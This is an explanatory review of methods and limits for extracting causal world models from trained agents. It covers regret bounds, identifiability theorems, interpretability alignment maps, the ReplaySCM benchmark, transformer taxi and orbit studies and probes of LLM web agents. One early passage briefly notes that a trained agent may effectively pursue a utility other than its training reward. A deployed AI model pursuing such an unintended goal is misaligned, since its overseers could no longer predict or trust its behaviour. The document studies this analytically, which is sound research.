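*General agents contain world models* describes three problems, each of which derives one of a policy, a goal and a world model from the other two. Planning derives a policy from a model and a goal. Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers what an agent wants from what it does, derives a goal from a policy and a model. The extraction theorems derive a model from a policy and a goal. Levine notes that, without further assumptions, it is impossible even in principle to recover both the goal and the model from behaviour alone.

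Both dispatchers maximise expected utility. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, dropped that assumption too. They treated a policy as the result of applying a planning algorithm to a reward function, either of which could be anything, and proved that every policy can be split into the two in more than one way. For instance, an agent that perfectly minimises the negative of a score acts exactly like one that maximises the score, so watching it in more environments doesn't help. They also showed that a reasonable preference for simplicity can't separate the true split from others that would lead to high regret.

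### When to take the utility as given

The theorems take the utility as known. They require the agent's regret, measured by that utility, to be low under every shift, but the agent doesn't have to be trying to maximize it. Researchers can check the regret directly if they can simulate the shifts and calculate the highest achievable utility. If a network passes this check, its policy determines the model, whatever the network is trying to maximize. Taking the utility as known is therefore sound for networks that researchers can test in a simulator and for predictors scored on their forecasts. It is also fairly safe for agents that receive their goal as an input, since the tester chooses the goal and can measure how often the agent achieves it.

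The assumption is much less well supported when nobody can measure regret across the shifts. The reward used in training may then be a poor guide to the agent's utility. Levine warns that a trained agent often effectively pursues a different utility, especially when its circumstances differ from those of training.

This is a particular problem when looking for an agent's false beliefs. If the delivery drone sets its pizza down on a highway, it may have a bad map or a bad goal. Its regret is high, so the theorems don't apply, and an observer has to assume either the map or the goal to infer the other.

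### Predicting an agent from what it has already done

An observer who knows the agent's utility may still be unable to query the agent about shifts. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) works out how far an observer can predict an agent's decisions in a new environment after watching it in an old one. The paper assumes that the agent maximises expected utility under an internal causal model and is "grounded", meaning that its beliefs about the effects of each decision are correct in the old environment. The observer sees the agent's decisions and their results, and the agent must sometimes try each option.

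Bellot and colleagues give the example of a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1. Doctors want to use it on patients who also take a second drug, which fixes everyone's blood pressure at a level that 40% of patients have naturally. Among those 40%, treatment 1 always works and treatment 0 works half the time. But nobody has seen how the other 60% respond to either treatment at that blood pressure. Bellot and colleagues construct two causal models that agree on all the existing data. In the first, if everyone takes the second drug, treatment 1 works for 80% of patients and treatment 0 for 20%. In the second, the figures are 40% and 80%. The AI could have either model, and would choose treatment 1 under the first and treatment 0 under the second.

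Their first theorem gives the exact condition for ruling a decision out. If the AI observes nothing about the patient before choosing, the smallest possible advantage of treatment 1 over treatment 0, in the AI's own estimation, is

P₁(works, z) − P₀(works, z) − (1 − P₀(z)),

where z is the blood pressure in question and the subscripts show the treatment. The first two terms come from patients whose response at that blood pressure is known. The last assumes the worst about everyone else, namely that treatment 0 works for all of them and treatment 1 for none. Here the result is 0.4 − 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4. Had it been above zero, the observer could have been sure that the AI wouldn't choose treatment 0. With the same success rates, that would happen if more than two thirds of patients had the blood pressure naturally.

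Bellot and colleagues also calculated what happens under weaker assumptions:

| What the observer can assume | Smallest possible advantage of treatment 1 | Smallest possible advantage of treatment 0 |
|---|---|---|
| The second drug fixes blood pressure, and the AI's beliefs match the data | −0.40 | −0.80 |
| The same, but the AI's beliefs may be off by up to 0.1 | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| The AI pursues its own measure of health, which agrees at least 90% of the time when a patient is healthy | −0.64 | −0.82 |
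| In a new population, 90% of patients have the blood pressure, for unknown reasons | −0.55 | −1 |
| Something has changed about blood pressure, but nobody knows what | −1 | −1 |

The observer cannot rule out either treatment in any row. The last row reflects a general theorem that if an agent knows which mechanisms have changed but not how, its past behaviour places no limits on what it will prefer. The third row, however, shows that a partly known goal still gives some information.

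These limits don't contradict the 2024 theorems, because Bellot and colleagues' observer watches the agent in one environment, while the extractor in the earlier work uses the agent's responses to every shift. A further theorem connects the two cases by showing that the bounds tighten when the agent is grounded in several environments with interventions on different variables.

Knowing how the agent acts under every shift in the family would still leave some of its beliefs undetermined, because a causal Bayesian network describes probabilities, not what would have happened to a particular patient under a different treatment. Suppose half of all patients recover whichever treatment they get. The choice may make no difference to anyone, or each treatment may cure exactly the patients the other doesn't. An agent that maximises average recovery would act the same way in both cases, so its choices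 can't show whether it believes changing a patient's treatment could do harm.

### Many algorithms in one small network

More than one explanation can pass the same tests of a network's internals, even though these tests examine how the network reaches a decision and not just which one it reaches. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* counted the competing explanations in networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three units each and had learned to output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs was 1.

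The first search found 85 circuits, subsets of the units and connections that can do the whole task alone. Each circuit had an average of about 536 interpretations in which every unit acts as a logic gate, making 45,543 in total. This count excludes trivial differences such as reversing the meanings of 0 and 1. The second search began with two candidate algorithms and tried to match their variables to groups of units. It found 159 matches with perfect interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), meaning that every swap gave the predicted answer, and these included matches for both algorithms.

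As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations per network rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had just one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had just one perfect match. Choosing the explanation with the fewest parts still didn't leave just one.

The number of explanations may partly reflect the simplicity of the task, since a task with only four possible inputs hardly tests an explanation. The number fell significantly when networks had to learn several logic functions at once, but the decline stopped being significant after four functions. The problem also occurred in a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, where the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that worked.

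Accepting several explanations of the same network is harder to defend when the aim is to predict what an agent will do in new situations, where the explanations may disagree. For other aims, perhaps it doesn't matter which explanation is right, as long as each one predicts the network's behaviour and allows people to control it.

### Maps that can match anything

The rotation in distributed alignment search is one kind of alignment map, a reversible recoding of a layer's activations that shows where each variable of the proposed algorithm is supposed to be. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if this map can be any reversible function. They proved that any algorithm for a task then matches any network perfectly, provided that:

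- the possible inputs are countable, as the set of all finite texts is;
- no two inputs produce the same activations in any layer;
- every layer has some setting of its activations that produces each possible output;
- the network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order;
- the network solves the task.

The match covers all swaps that use values from real inputs, which are the swaps researchers normally make. Roughly, this is because each input produces its own distinct activations. A flexible enough map can therefore determine which inputs went into a swap and output activations that lead to the answer the algorithm requires. So if the doctor network met these conditions, a version that listed switch points (agent B) would pass every such test for being a version that calculates from a causal graph (agent A).

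The proof shows only that such a map exists. To see whether training could find one, Sutter and colleagues used the task of comparing two pairs of objects, on which Geiger and colleagues first tested distributed alignment search. With linear maps, the natural algorithm fitted the early layers well and the third layer much less well, which seemed to show where the network computes the algorithm. With nonlinear maps, the fit was nearly perfect in every layer. The most complex maps reached an IIA of over 80% even on untrained networks with random weights.

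Sutter and colleagues found a starker example in Pythia, a set of language models of different sizes. They used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should end in "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one internal variable, which records the order of the names. Nonlinear maps matched this algorithm to untrained models of every size with an IIA of 100%. An untrained model can't do the task, so the solution must have come from the map.

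On the task with pairs, Sutter and colleagues also tried an algorithm that copies the first object and then works out the answer in one step. Its IIA stayed at about 50% with every kind of map they tried, although the theorem implies that a perfect map exists. They think those maps weren't powerful enough. So whether a search succeeds or fails, it gives only weak evidence about whether the algorithm is present.

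### Ways to narrow the choice

One response is to allow only linear maps. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, linear maps fitted better as the model's performance improved during training, while a complex nonlinear map fitted almost perfectly from the start. Limiting the maps can also lead researchers to better variables, as it did when linear probes recovered the Othello board poorly.

Networks may store some things nonlinearly, and a linear map would miss them. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma. They lean towards the linear explanation in the Pythia case but admit they can't give a formal reason for preferring it.

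A more flexible reply is to allow any map but prefer simpler ones. Maps with one or two layers fitted the Pythia model perfectly only later in training, so the complexity of the map needed carries information about what the model has learned. But it is hard to decide how much accuracy a map must gain to justify being more complex. Researchers who work with probes have argued about the same trade-off for years without settling it.

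Testing on new interventions looks the most promising. When Sutter and colleagues fitted maps on sentences with one set of names and tested them on sentences with another, IIA was low. The maps had apparently learned to handle particular names. The new test cases have to be different in kind, though, because the same maps did well on new sentences that reused the old names. Holding out some of the data would therefore not have revealed the problem.

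For the doctor network, one could fit the alignment on shifts that fix a disease as present or absent, then test it on shifts that reverse everyone's disease status. The alignment should pass this test if it has located the stored probabilities, but fail if it has only memorised answers for the first kind of shift. This suggestion is based on the Pythia result, and no one has reported trying it.

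### Different ways to divide up the world

The competing models discussed so far all use the same variables. In the theorems, the extractor is given these variables, but someone studying an unfamiliar system may have to find them, and more than one set of variables can usually describe the same facts.

Suppose W means that a patient has exactly one of the doctor's two diseases, X and Y. X and W together determine Y, so the pair (X, W) contains the same information as (X, Y). In the doctor's ward, W occurs in 20% of patients without X and 30% of patients with X. A model with an arrow from X to W therefore predicts the same mix of patients as the original model with an arrow from X to Y. It also makes the right predictions when someone cures or causes X.

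Giving everybody Y looks different in the two models. In the original model, it changes Y regardless of X. In the rival model, it sets W to 0 for patients with X and to 1 for patients without it. An intervention that is simple in one set of variables is thus complicated in the other, and this difference can reveal which set the intervention acts on.

Causal representation learning is the study of when one can recover hidden variables, and the causal links between them, from data that mix them together, such as the pixels of an image. Without interventions or other strong assumptions, this is generally impossible. Chandler Squires and colleagues proved in 2023 that one intervention on each hidden variable is enough when the causal links and the mixing are both linear. They also showed that if any variable lacks an intervention, different models can fit the data equally well. Julius von Kügelgen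 and colleagues proved a result the same year that doesn't assume linearity but requires two different interventions on each variable, both of which cut the variable off from its causes. Interventions that don't cut a variable off from its causes typically give weaker guarantees, because the recovered variable may remain mixed with them.

Even the best of these results leave some freedom to relabel the variables. The recovered variables have no names or fixed order, and their scales are arbitrary. In the linear case, each scale can only be stretched or shifted, but in the general case, any one-to-one recoding of a variable's values works equally well. In the doctor example, we would not know which variable stands for which disease, or whether 1 means that the disease is present or absent. This ambiguity does not affect predictions about the effects of interventions, and it is quite different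 from confusing Y with W. Saulus and colleagues use anchors to get a similar result without interventions, by assuming that each hidden factor has neurons of its own.

Suppose two agents predict the same observations equally well but use different hidden variables. Levine describes John Wentworth and David Lorell's "natural latents" as a first answer to whether one agent's variables must translate into the other's. A hidden variable is a natural latent if it explains all the correlation between separate parts of the data and any one part is enough to work out its value.

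For example, suppose a building has 100 smoke alarms whose errors are independent. Once we know whether there is smoke, seeing one half of the alarms doesn't help us predict the other half. We can also be almost certain whether there is smoke from either half alone. So smoke is very nearly a natural latent for the alarms.

The exact case has a short proof. Let Λ be one agent's variable, which explains all the correlation between the two halves, and let Λ′ be the other agent's, which can be worked out from either half. Given Λ, the two halves are independent, so the values of Λ′ worked out from each half are independent too. But these values are always equal, and a quantity can be independent of itself only if it is fixed. Λ′ is therefore fixed once Λ is known, which means that Λ determines Λ′. If both variables meet both conditions, each determines the other, so the agents' concepts differ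 only in their labels. Wentworth and Lorell proved that this result still holds under small errors in the conditions.

This result applies only in some cases. The doctor's diseases, for example, are natural latents only if several separate symptoms each reveal them. The result also covers only variables, not the causal arrows between them, so two agents could agree completely about what smoke and fire are and still disagree about which causes the other.

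### What labelled shifts add

A known shift family gives the extractor labelled interventions, which can help it identify the agent's goal as well as its world model. Suppose that someone starts a fire with probability q and otherwise prevents one, and that both dispatchers know this. They now agree on the probability of a fire, but the first sends an engine once q exceeds one in six, while the second waits until it exceeds three in eight. The extractor can infer from these thresholds that they put the loss at 5 and 1.67 respectively, and then recover their different beliefs from their choices in other shifts.

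The same reasoning works for any unmediated task with two decisions if neither is best in every state. Mixtures of fully specified states show how much better one decision is than the other in each state, up to a common scale. The formulas that recover probabilities use only ratios of these differences. This is an inference from the algebra of switch points, not part of the published theorems. It requires shifts that fix every variable the utility depends on, and an agent that maximises expected utility and fully believes the label. A dispatcher who doubted the warnings about fires would look like one who believed them but didn't mind fires much. Armstrong and Mindermann's result implies that adding more shifts can't remove the need for some assumption of this kind.

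Labels do less to identify the algorithm inside the network, because a label is just another input to the network. Sutter and colleagues' theorem still applies if its other conditions hold and the labels are countable, as they are when mixing proportions have finitely many digits. An unrestricted map could then match the network to any algorithm under every shift in the family. The family does provide many new tests whose correct answers researchers can calculate, but these help only if researchers limit the maps or hold back whole kinds of shift from the fitting.

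A label such as "do(Y = 1)" removes much of the ambiguity about the variables, since it identifies a variable and the value it was set to. The full family also contains several interventions on each variable, more than the theorems of causal representation learning require. But those theorems assume that the learner has rich data generated by the hidden variables, so they don't show that an agent's choices alone would be enough to identify the variables if the labels only numbered the interventions.

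Naming the environment's variables also doesn't determine which ones the network uses. The network might encode X and W for each patient and translate any label that mentions Y into those terms. A linear map couldn't recover Y from such a network, because Y depends on whether X and W differ, but a slightly more complex map could. So whether the network counts as representing Y would depend on which maps researchers allow.

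## Checking an extracted model against the true process

The theorems guarantee an accurate model only if the agent's regret is low under every shift in the family. Richens and Everitt ensured this in their simulation by calculating the agent's choices from the true model. Researchers who study a trained network have to measure its regret instead. They can't test every shift, because even two interventions can be mixed in infinitely many ways.

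### Testing the regret bound

A tester who knows the true process can easily calculate regret under a single shift by subtracting the average utility of the agent's decision from that of the best decision. If the tester can only simulate the process, estimating regret takes a lot of data. Under do(X = 0), for example, giving the painkiller has a utility of either −2 or +2, and estimating the average to within 0.05 with 95% confidence takes about 3,900 simulated patients.

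Generalizing from single shifts to the whole family is harder. Suppose the doctor's regret is at most 0.1 in each of 300 shifts that the tester picks at random. The tester can then be 95% confident that at most 1% of shifts drawn the same way would break the bound. But the theorems require the bound to hold for every shift, and the extractor gets its information from shifts near the doctor's switch points, which could all be among the exceptions.

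Average regret can hide this kind of failure. Suppose the doctor thinks that 35% of patients without X have Y, when the true figure is 20%. In mixtures of do(X = 0) and do(X = 0, Y = 1), she keeps giving the drug until q reaches 0.77, although she should stop at 0.625. She makes the right decision for 86% of the values of q, and her average regret is only 0.033, but her regret just before she stops is 0.46. Someone who mistook the average for a worst-case bound would expect the extracted probability to be within about 0.013 of the truth, when it is off by 0.15.

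The tester can find the worst regret by checking only a few values of q. Because q is a mixture weight, a fixed policy's expected utility is a straight line in q. The best achievable utility is the highest of several such lines, so the regret, which is the gap between the two, is always largest at one end of any interval where the agent's policy stays the same. If the doctor switches only once, the tester needs to check only four points: q = 0, q = 1, and the points immediately before and after the switch. With three or more interventions, the worst regret is at a corner of a region where the policy stays the same. The published proofs don't need this shortcut because they take the regret bound as given.

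The shortcut works only if the tester knows everywhere the policy changes. A doctor who wrongly withheld the drug when q was between 0.1003 and 0.1004 would lose about 1.7 there, and a tester who tried every multiple of 0.001 would miss the error. No finite number of tests can rule out such errors, so the tester has to assume something about how the agent's decisions vary with q. The tester should also search for shifts that break the bound, since random shifts may rarely do so.

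There can also be too many interventions to test. A yes-or-no variable has four local interventions (leave it alone, set it to 0, set it to 1 or reverse it), so 20 such variables have about a trillion combinations, not counting mixtures. One compromise is to test the bound only on the mixtures that the extractor uses, which involve four pairs of interventions in the doctor example.

### Comparing the network, its choices and the truth

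Researchers may have three values for each probability: the one they read from the network's activations, the one the agent's choices imply, and the true one.

Researchers can test whether they have found the number that the agent uses by comparing the value read from its internals with the value inferred from its choices. This test doesn't require knowing the true value. Comparing the value inferred from choices with the true value tests the theorems' premise that the agent's regret is bounded. If the bound holds, the inferred and true values can differ only slightly. A larger difference means that the bound was false, the extractor used the wrong payoffs, the agent misunderstood the shifts, or there were too few samples.

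The direct comparison between the internal reading and the truth is the least informative on its own, because a probe may have computed the true value from information in the input, or the network may contain the value without using it.

Take the probability of Y under do(X = 0), which is really 0.2, and suppose a tester has concluded that the doctor network's regret is at most 0.1:

| Internal reading | Value implied by choices | Diagnosis |
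|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.16 to 0.24 | Everything fits, though only an edit can show that the network uses the number |
| 0.35 | 0.16 to 0.24 | The reading is wrong, or the network doesn't use this number |
| 0.35 | 0.35 | The network has a false belief, and the regret bound was false |
| 0.2 | 0.35 | The network contains the right number but uses it badly or not at all, and the regret bound was false |

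In the second row, a network that used 0.35 and the correct payoffs would switch at 0.77, but this one switches somewhere between 0.59 and 0.66. Researchers can edit the number they found to see which explanation is right. If the switch point doesn't move, the network doesn't use that number. If it moves as it would for a starting value of 0.2, the probe is reading the right part of the network on the wrong scale.

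A second error could also cancel the first. A network that put the probability at 0.35 and the drug's cost at 2.375 instead of 2 would still switch at exactly 0.625, the correct point. But in mixtures of do(X = 1) and do(X = 1, Y = 0), the wrong cost would make it switch at 0.49 instead of 0.357 and lose up to 0.375. Low regret across the whole family therefore leaves little room for errors that cancel.

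In the third row, the network switches at 2/(2 + 0.6) = 0.77, where giving the drug actually yields 2 − 3.2 × 0.77 = −0.46 and withholding it yields 0. The network can lose up to 0.46, so its maximum regret was never below 0.1. The extraction still succeeded because it revealed a false belief, and finding false beliefs is one of the main reasons to extract a model.

### Scoring the extracted model

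The simplest score is the error in each probability, but how much error is acceptable depends on the probability. For a variable that directly affects the payoff, the algebra behind Theorem 2 gives a limit of roughly

γ ≈ δ · (1 + |Δ₁|/Δ₂) / |β(c′) − β(c″)|

when regret is small. Here Δ₁ and Δ₂ are the differences in payoff between the two decisions under the two interventions in the mixture. The denominator is how much the variable changes the advantage of one decision over the other. For a regret of 0.1, the limits are:

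| Probability | True value | Largest error allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Y = 1 under do(X = 0) | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| Y = 1 under do(X = 1) | 0.7 | 0.07 |
| X = 1 under do(Y = 0) | 0.5 | 0.18 |
| X = 1 under do(Y = 1) | 0.5 | 0.23 |

An error of 0.1 in either probability of X is therefore unremarkable. The same error in the first row is two and a half times the limit, so the regret bound must be false. Dividing each error by its own limit is better than averaging the four errors, which would hide this violation.

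Testers should count missing and false links separately. The extraction rule never adds a false link when the regret bound holds, so even one means that something has gone wrong. A missing link matters only if its effect is large. Structural Hamming distance, a common measure, counts the links one would have to add, remove or reverse, but it treats all these errors alike.

The extracted model should also predict the effects of interventions that the extractor did not use. If the extractor used only shifts that fix a disease as present or absent, the tester can check what share of patients the model predicts will have Y after an intervention that cures X and reverses everyone's Y status. The correct answer is 80%. The tester also needs a baseline for the model's score. Richens and Everitt used a random guess that gave each of the four combinations of X and Y a probability of 1/4 and set the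 direction of the arrow by coin toss.

The sufficiency theorem (Theorem 3) suggests a more practical test: making decisions with the extracted model and measuring their regret in the true process. If the model gives Y a probability of 0.24 instead of 0.2, a planner using it would switch at 0.658. Its regret would be at most 0.105, so it would do about as well as the doctor.

The tester should also try new payoffs. Suppose a second drug carries a penalty of 1.6 and brings relief worth 4 to anyone with X. On the ordinary ward, where half the patients have X, giving everyone the drug has an average payoff of 0.4 per patient. But the extracted model could put the share of patients with X at 33% and still be within its error limit. The planner would then calculate an average payoff of −0.28 and withhold the drug, giving up 0.4 per patient, which is four times the doctor's maximum regret.

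### Running the model on new interventions

*ReplaySCM* (Batzoglou, 2026) gives a detailed design for scoring causal models on held-out interventions. The benchmark, released in May 2026, has 1,300 problems for language models. Each problem contains records of a small system of yes-or-no variables under several interventions, and the language model must write the rule for each variable that has causes, using "not", "and", "or", "exclusive or" and "if and only if".

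A program then runs the rules on interventions that weren't in the problem. It sets the intervened variables to their new values, copies from the record the values of any other variables that have no causes, and calculates the rest. Only the calculated values affect the score, so different formulas that always give the same answers get the same score.

This is more demanding than comparing graphs. Suppose an alarm sounds if there is smoke or if someone presses a test button. A model that replaces "or" with "exclusive or" still has the correct graph. If no record includes both smoke and a pressed button, the model also fits all the data, and its error appears only when someone forces both to happen at once.

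GPT-5.4, the best of the language models tested when the causal order was hidden, had these results:

| Measure | Causal order given | Causal order hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Match between proposed and true links (F1, where 1 is perfect) | 0.945 | 0.891 |
| Problems with every link right | 39% | 28% |
| Problems where the rules fit all the given records | 61% | 63% |
| Problems where they also fit every new intervention | 34% | 29% |

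A model can therefore score about 0.9 for its links and still usually fail under new interventions. A model that fits the known interventions can also fail under new ones. When the order was hidden, only 47% of GPT-5.4's answers that fitted all the given records also passed every new test. A program that searched systematically for rules did better, at 60%.

These failures occurred partly because more than one set of rules fitted the records. In another version of the benchmark, Batzoglou added interventions until they ruled out every alternative that the language models or two search programs had found. Every language-model answer that fitted the given records then passed all the new tests. This doesn't prove that only one set of rules still fits, because nobody searched every possibility.

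Researchers who extract a model from an agent could use the same strategy by looking for a rival model that fits all the agent's answers so far, then querying the agent on a shift where the two models disagree. Language models may be able to help find the rival and the shift. One set of problems supplied a correct model and asked for a different one that fitted the same records, along with an intervention that would distinguish the two. Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded on 95% of these problems when the causal order was hidden, although it had solved only 11% of the original versions from scratch.

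ReplaySCM would need changes to work for the doctor's ward, because its rules are deterministic and all its variables are visible. A version for the ward would compare predicted probabilities with true ones. The benchmark also tests whether a language model can infer a causal model from records, which doesn't show whether the network already contains one.

### Controls

A high accuracy score means little unless the same method scores lower on controls, the most basic of which is an untrained network. In the easy condition of *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, for example, groups of activations from untrained networks recovered the true transition probabilities about as well as groups from trained networks.

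Another control is an agent that does well in training but fails under shifts. If a method finds the same causal model in this agent as in a robust one, the method hasn't found what makes the robust agent robust. But an agent can also fail because it uses a good model badly. A clearer control is a network whose training data can't have revealed the direction of causation, such as one trained only on the doctor's medical records. If a method keeps finding the correct direction in such networks, the information must come from the method or the people using it.

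The most informative control is an agent trained on a process that researchers have altered. They could train one network on the doctor's ward and another on the second hospital, where the records look the same but Y causes X. The method should find opposite arrows in the two networks. Researchers could also change the 0.2 to 0.6 in the training process and keep everything else the same. The extracted value should change to about 0.6, while the other probabilities that define the process should stay the same.

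Researchers should also try to fit the wrong hospital's model to each network. Unrestricted alignment maps can match a network to almost any algorithm, so a good fit for the correct model is convincing only if the wrong model fits badly.

### Taxi routes from an incoherent map

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, showed why these tests are needed even when a model performs well on ordinary data. They trained transformers on directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan, where the true map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Some transformers learned from the shortest route for each journey, some from the shortest routes after random changes to street lengths, and some from random walks.

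By the usual measures, the networks did very well. They produced a legal next turn nearly 100% of the time, usually found the shortest route, and appeared to encode the taxi's location in their activations.

Vafa and colleagues use a simple game to show why such results can mislead. Players take turns dropping discs into seven columns that each hold 1,000 discs, until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions. Every move is legal until a column fills up, so looking one move ahead almost never distinguishes two boards.

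Their tests therefore use longer sequences. They rely on the Myhill–Nerode theorem, which implies that for any two distinct states, some sequence of moves is possible from one but not from the other. The tests examine two abilities:

- **Compression.** If two journeys end at the same intersection, the network should allow the same onward routes after both.
- **Distinction.** If two journeys end at different intersections, the network should recognise which routes are possible from only one of them. Precision is the share of the differences it draws that are real, and recall is the share of the real differences that it draws.

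The program that chooses columns at random has a recall of zero. The taxi networks also did much worse on these tests than on next-turn accuracy. When Vafa and colleagues reconstructed the map implied by each network's routes, it contained streets with physically impossible directions and flyovers above other streets. The networks' route-finding broke down when detours were introduced. The researchers found similar incoherence in networks trained on Othello and on logic puzzles.

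This study compares an agent's choices with the truth. Beckmann and colleagues later looked inside a taxi network trained on random walks and found that it represented the correct next intersection for most streets. The network's internal map therefore seems better than the map its behaviour implies, as in the last row of the diagnosis table.

The choice of test also affects how inaccurate the implied map looks. These networks give every turn some probability, so Vafa and colleagues had to choose a minimum probability at which a turn counts as allowed. Wrongly allowing a turn after only a few unusual journeys can add a false street to a network's map, even if the network almost never takes that turn.

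### Orbits without gravity

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a network that predicts the motion of planets has learned Newton's laws. They trained a transformer on simulated solar systems with randomly chosen masses, positions and velocities. Each training sequence contained 1,000 observations of where the planets and their sun were. The network predicted orbits accurately, even in solar systems it hadn't trained on.

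They then tested what the network assumes when it has little data to go on, using a method they call an inductive bias probe:

1. Choose the true state that the answers should depend on. For two bodies in orbit, this is their relative positions, relative velocities and masses.
2. Generate many small datasets whose answers depend only on that state.
3. Train a copy of the network briefly on each dataset and record its answers to new inputs.
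4. Check whether the copies give similar answers to inputs with similar states and different answers to inputs with different states. Compare the results with those of an ideal learner that is given the true state.

If there are finitely many possible states and the answers are yes or no, step 4 gives two scores. The first is how often the copies give the same answer to two inputs that share a state, and the second is how often they give different answers to two inputs with different states. Both are necessary, because a network that answered "yes" to everything would score perfectly on the first and zero on the second.

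The orbit network showed little tendency to rely on the Newtonian state. When Vafa and colleagues trained it to predict the force on a planet, its predictions were poor. They searched for the formula that best fit those predictions and found a nonsensical law of gravity that changed with the part of the data they used. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) reports that the forces did not emerge even with 20 billion tokens of training data, for reasons it describes as unclear.

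In Othello, copies of the networks tended to treat boards alike if they had the same legal next moves, even when the discs were in different places. This test measures which patterns a network learns easily, not all the information it contains, so the result is consistent with the finding that linear probes can read the whole board. A network can encode the board and still rely on something else when it learns a new task.

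The orbit network's predictions also contain more physics than its force predictions suggest. If x(t) is a planet's position at time t, its acceleration is approximately

[x(t + h) − 2x(t) + x(t − h)] / h²,

where h is the time between observations. Someone could therefore calculate accelerations from three successive predicted positions and try to work out the law of gravity from them. The predictions would have to be very accurate, since dividing by h² magnifies small errors. This is a form of behavioural extraction, and it could succeed even if the network itself never computes a force.

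### Do these results contradict the theorems?

A counterexample to the theorems would be an agent that has low regret under every known shift but whose choices imply a wrong model. None of these networks is one. The taxi networks learned from a city that never changed, and they did badly when detours forced them off their chosen routes. A detour is an intervention on the taxi's position, so an agent that handled every detour well would need a better map.

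The orbit network was trained on many combinations of masses and starting positions, but always with the same law of gravity. Nobody tested whether it could predict a planet's motion if gravity were half as strong or if something knocked the planet off course. Kepler could predict orbits from their shape without knowing about forces, and the network's task didn't require more than that. Orbits are also continuous, whereas the theorems cover variables with finitely many values.

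The taxi study shows how much the theorems depend on their worst-case premise. Vafa and colleagues prove that a network recovers the true map if it assigns a positive probability to exactly the legal turns after every possible journey, but they also show that almost perfect accuracy doesn't guarantee an almost perfect map. Theorem 2 derives an approximate model from approximate performance, but only if regret is low even under shifts that force the environment into unusual states. Turn accuracy averages over typical journeys, so it can be close to 100% when the map is wrong in places that taxis rarely visit.

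### When nobody knows the true process

Outside simulations, researchers usually don't know the true process, but several partial checks are still possible.

They can still compare the internal reading with the agent's choices and check whether the choices agree with one another. For example, the doctor's switch points of 0.625 and 0.357 imply that she should switch at 0.6 when someone mixes do(X = 0) with do(X = 1). If she switches at 0.5, no single causal model fits all her choices exactly. However, her choices can be consistent even if her beliefs are false. A doctor who consistently believed 0.35 instead of 0.2 would pass this check by switching at 0.77 and 0.75.

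Researchers can also compare the agent with other policies, including one derived from the extracted model. If another policy earns 0.2 more under a particular shift, the agent's regret there is at least 0.2. This comparison can disprove a regret bound without identifying the best possible policy, but it can't prove one, because an untried policy may do better.

A small experiment can test the most important probabilities directly. If doctors cured X in 100 randomly chosen patients who had it, the share who then had Y would have a standard error of about 0.04, which is small enough to distinguish 0.2 from 0.35. The extracted model shows which probabilities affect decisions most, so researchers can focus their limited experiments on those.

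Finally, researchers can train a network of the same kind on a process they know, then test the extraction method on that network. Success makes the method more credible, but the known process may be much simpler than the real one.

### Language-model agents

Agents built on language models are a natural target for these methods because a tester can describe a shift to them in words. But *Toward Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Agents*, a 2026 position paper by Aghzal, Geva and colleagues, reports that research on the internals of such agents is almost entirely absent from the literature. They found only studies of sequential decisions in toy environments or static settings, and no benchmarks for explaining what happens inside an agent as it acts.

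The usual methods may not work for three reasons. An agent's decision may depend on many parts of the network and its input, so there may be no single place to look. Each action changes what the agent sees next, which makes it hard to construct two runs that differ in only one respect. The outcome also depends on an outside environment that can change without warning.

Aghzal and colleagues illustrate these problems with a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, that navigated live websites. At each step, the agent received a list of the actions available on the page. Of its 2,071 actions over 300 episodes, 32.6% weren't on the list. It often tried to use page elements that didn't exist, such as a search box.

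A linear probe could predict these mistakes before the agent had written anything, with an AUROC of 0.80. When the agent started to name a page element, pushing its activations along the direction found by a later probe corrected up to 85% of the mistakes and spoiled 7% of the valid actions. But when only the format of the action list changed, the correction rate fell to 58%. Strengthening or weakening particular components corrected at most 8.9% of the mistakes.

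These experiments didn't recover a causal model of a website. The probe detects that a mistake is coming, but it doesn't show what the agent expects to happen when it clicks a button. Its sensitivity to the format suggests that the direction depends partly on how the list looks. Aghzal and colleagues studied one model on one type of task, and they don't claim that other methods would fail.

One of Aghzal and colleagues' tests does resemble a known shift. They took cases where the agent had chosen a valid action, removed that action from the list and ran the agent again. According to their online summary, the agent invented an action in 38% of these cases and chose another valid one in the other 62%. The agent could read which actions were still available, so it failed under many shifts it had been told about. An agent like this is unlikely to meet the theorems' premise.

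The action list also gives researchers some ground truth. They know which buttons are on a web page even if they don't know how the website works, so they can check an agent's beliefs about which buttons are there. To check its beliefs about what the buttons do, they could build a website with known rules and change those rules one at a time. Aghzal and colleagues call for benchmarks that specify the environment, the kinds of episodes, and the true cause of each failure.
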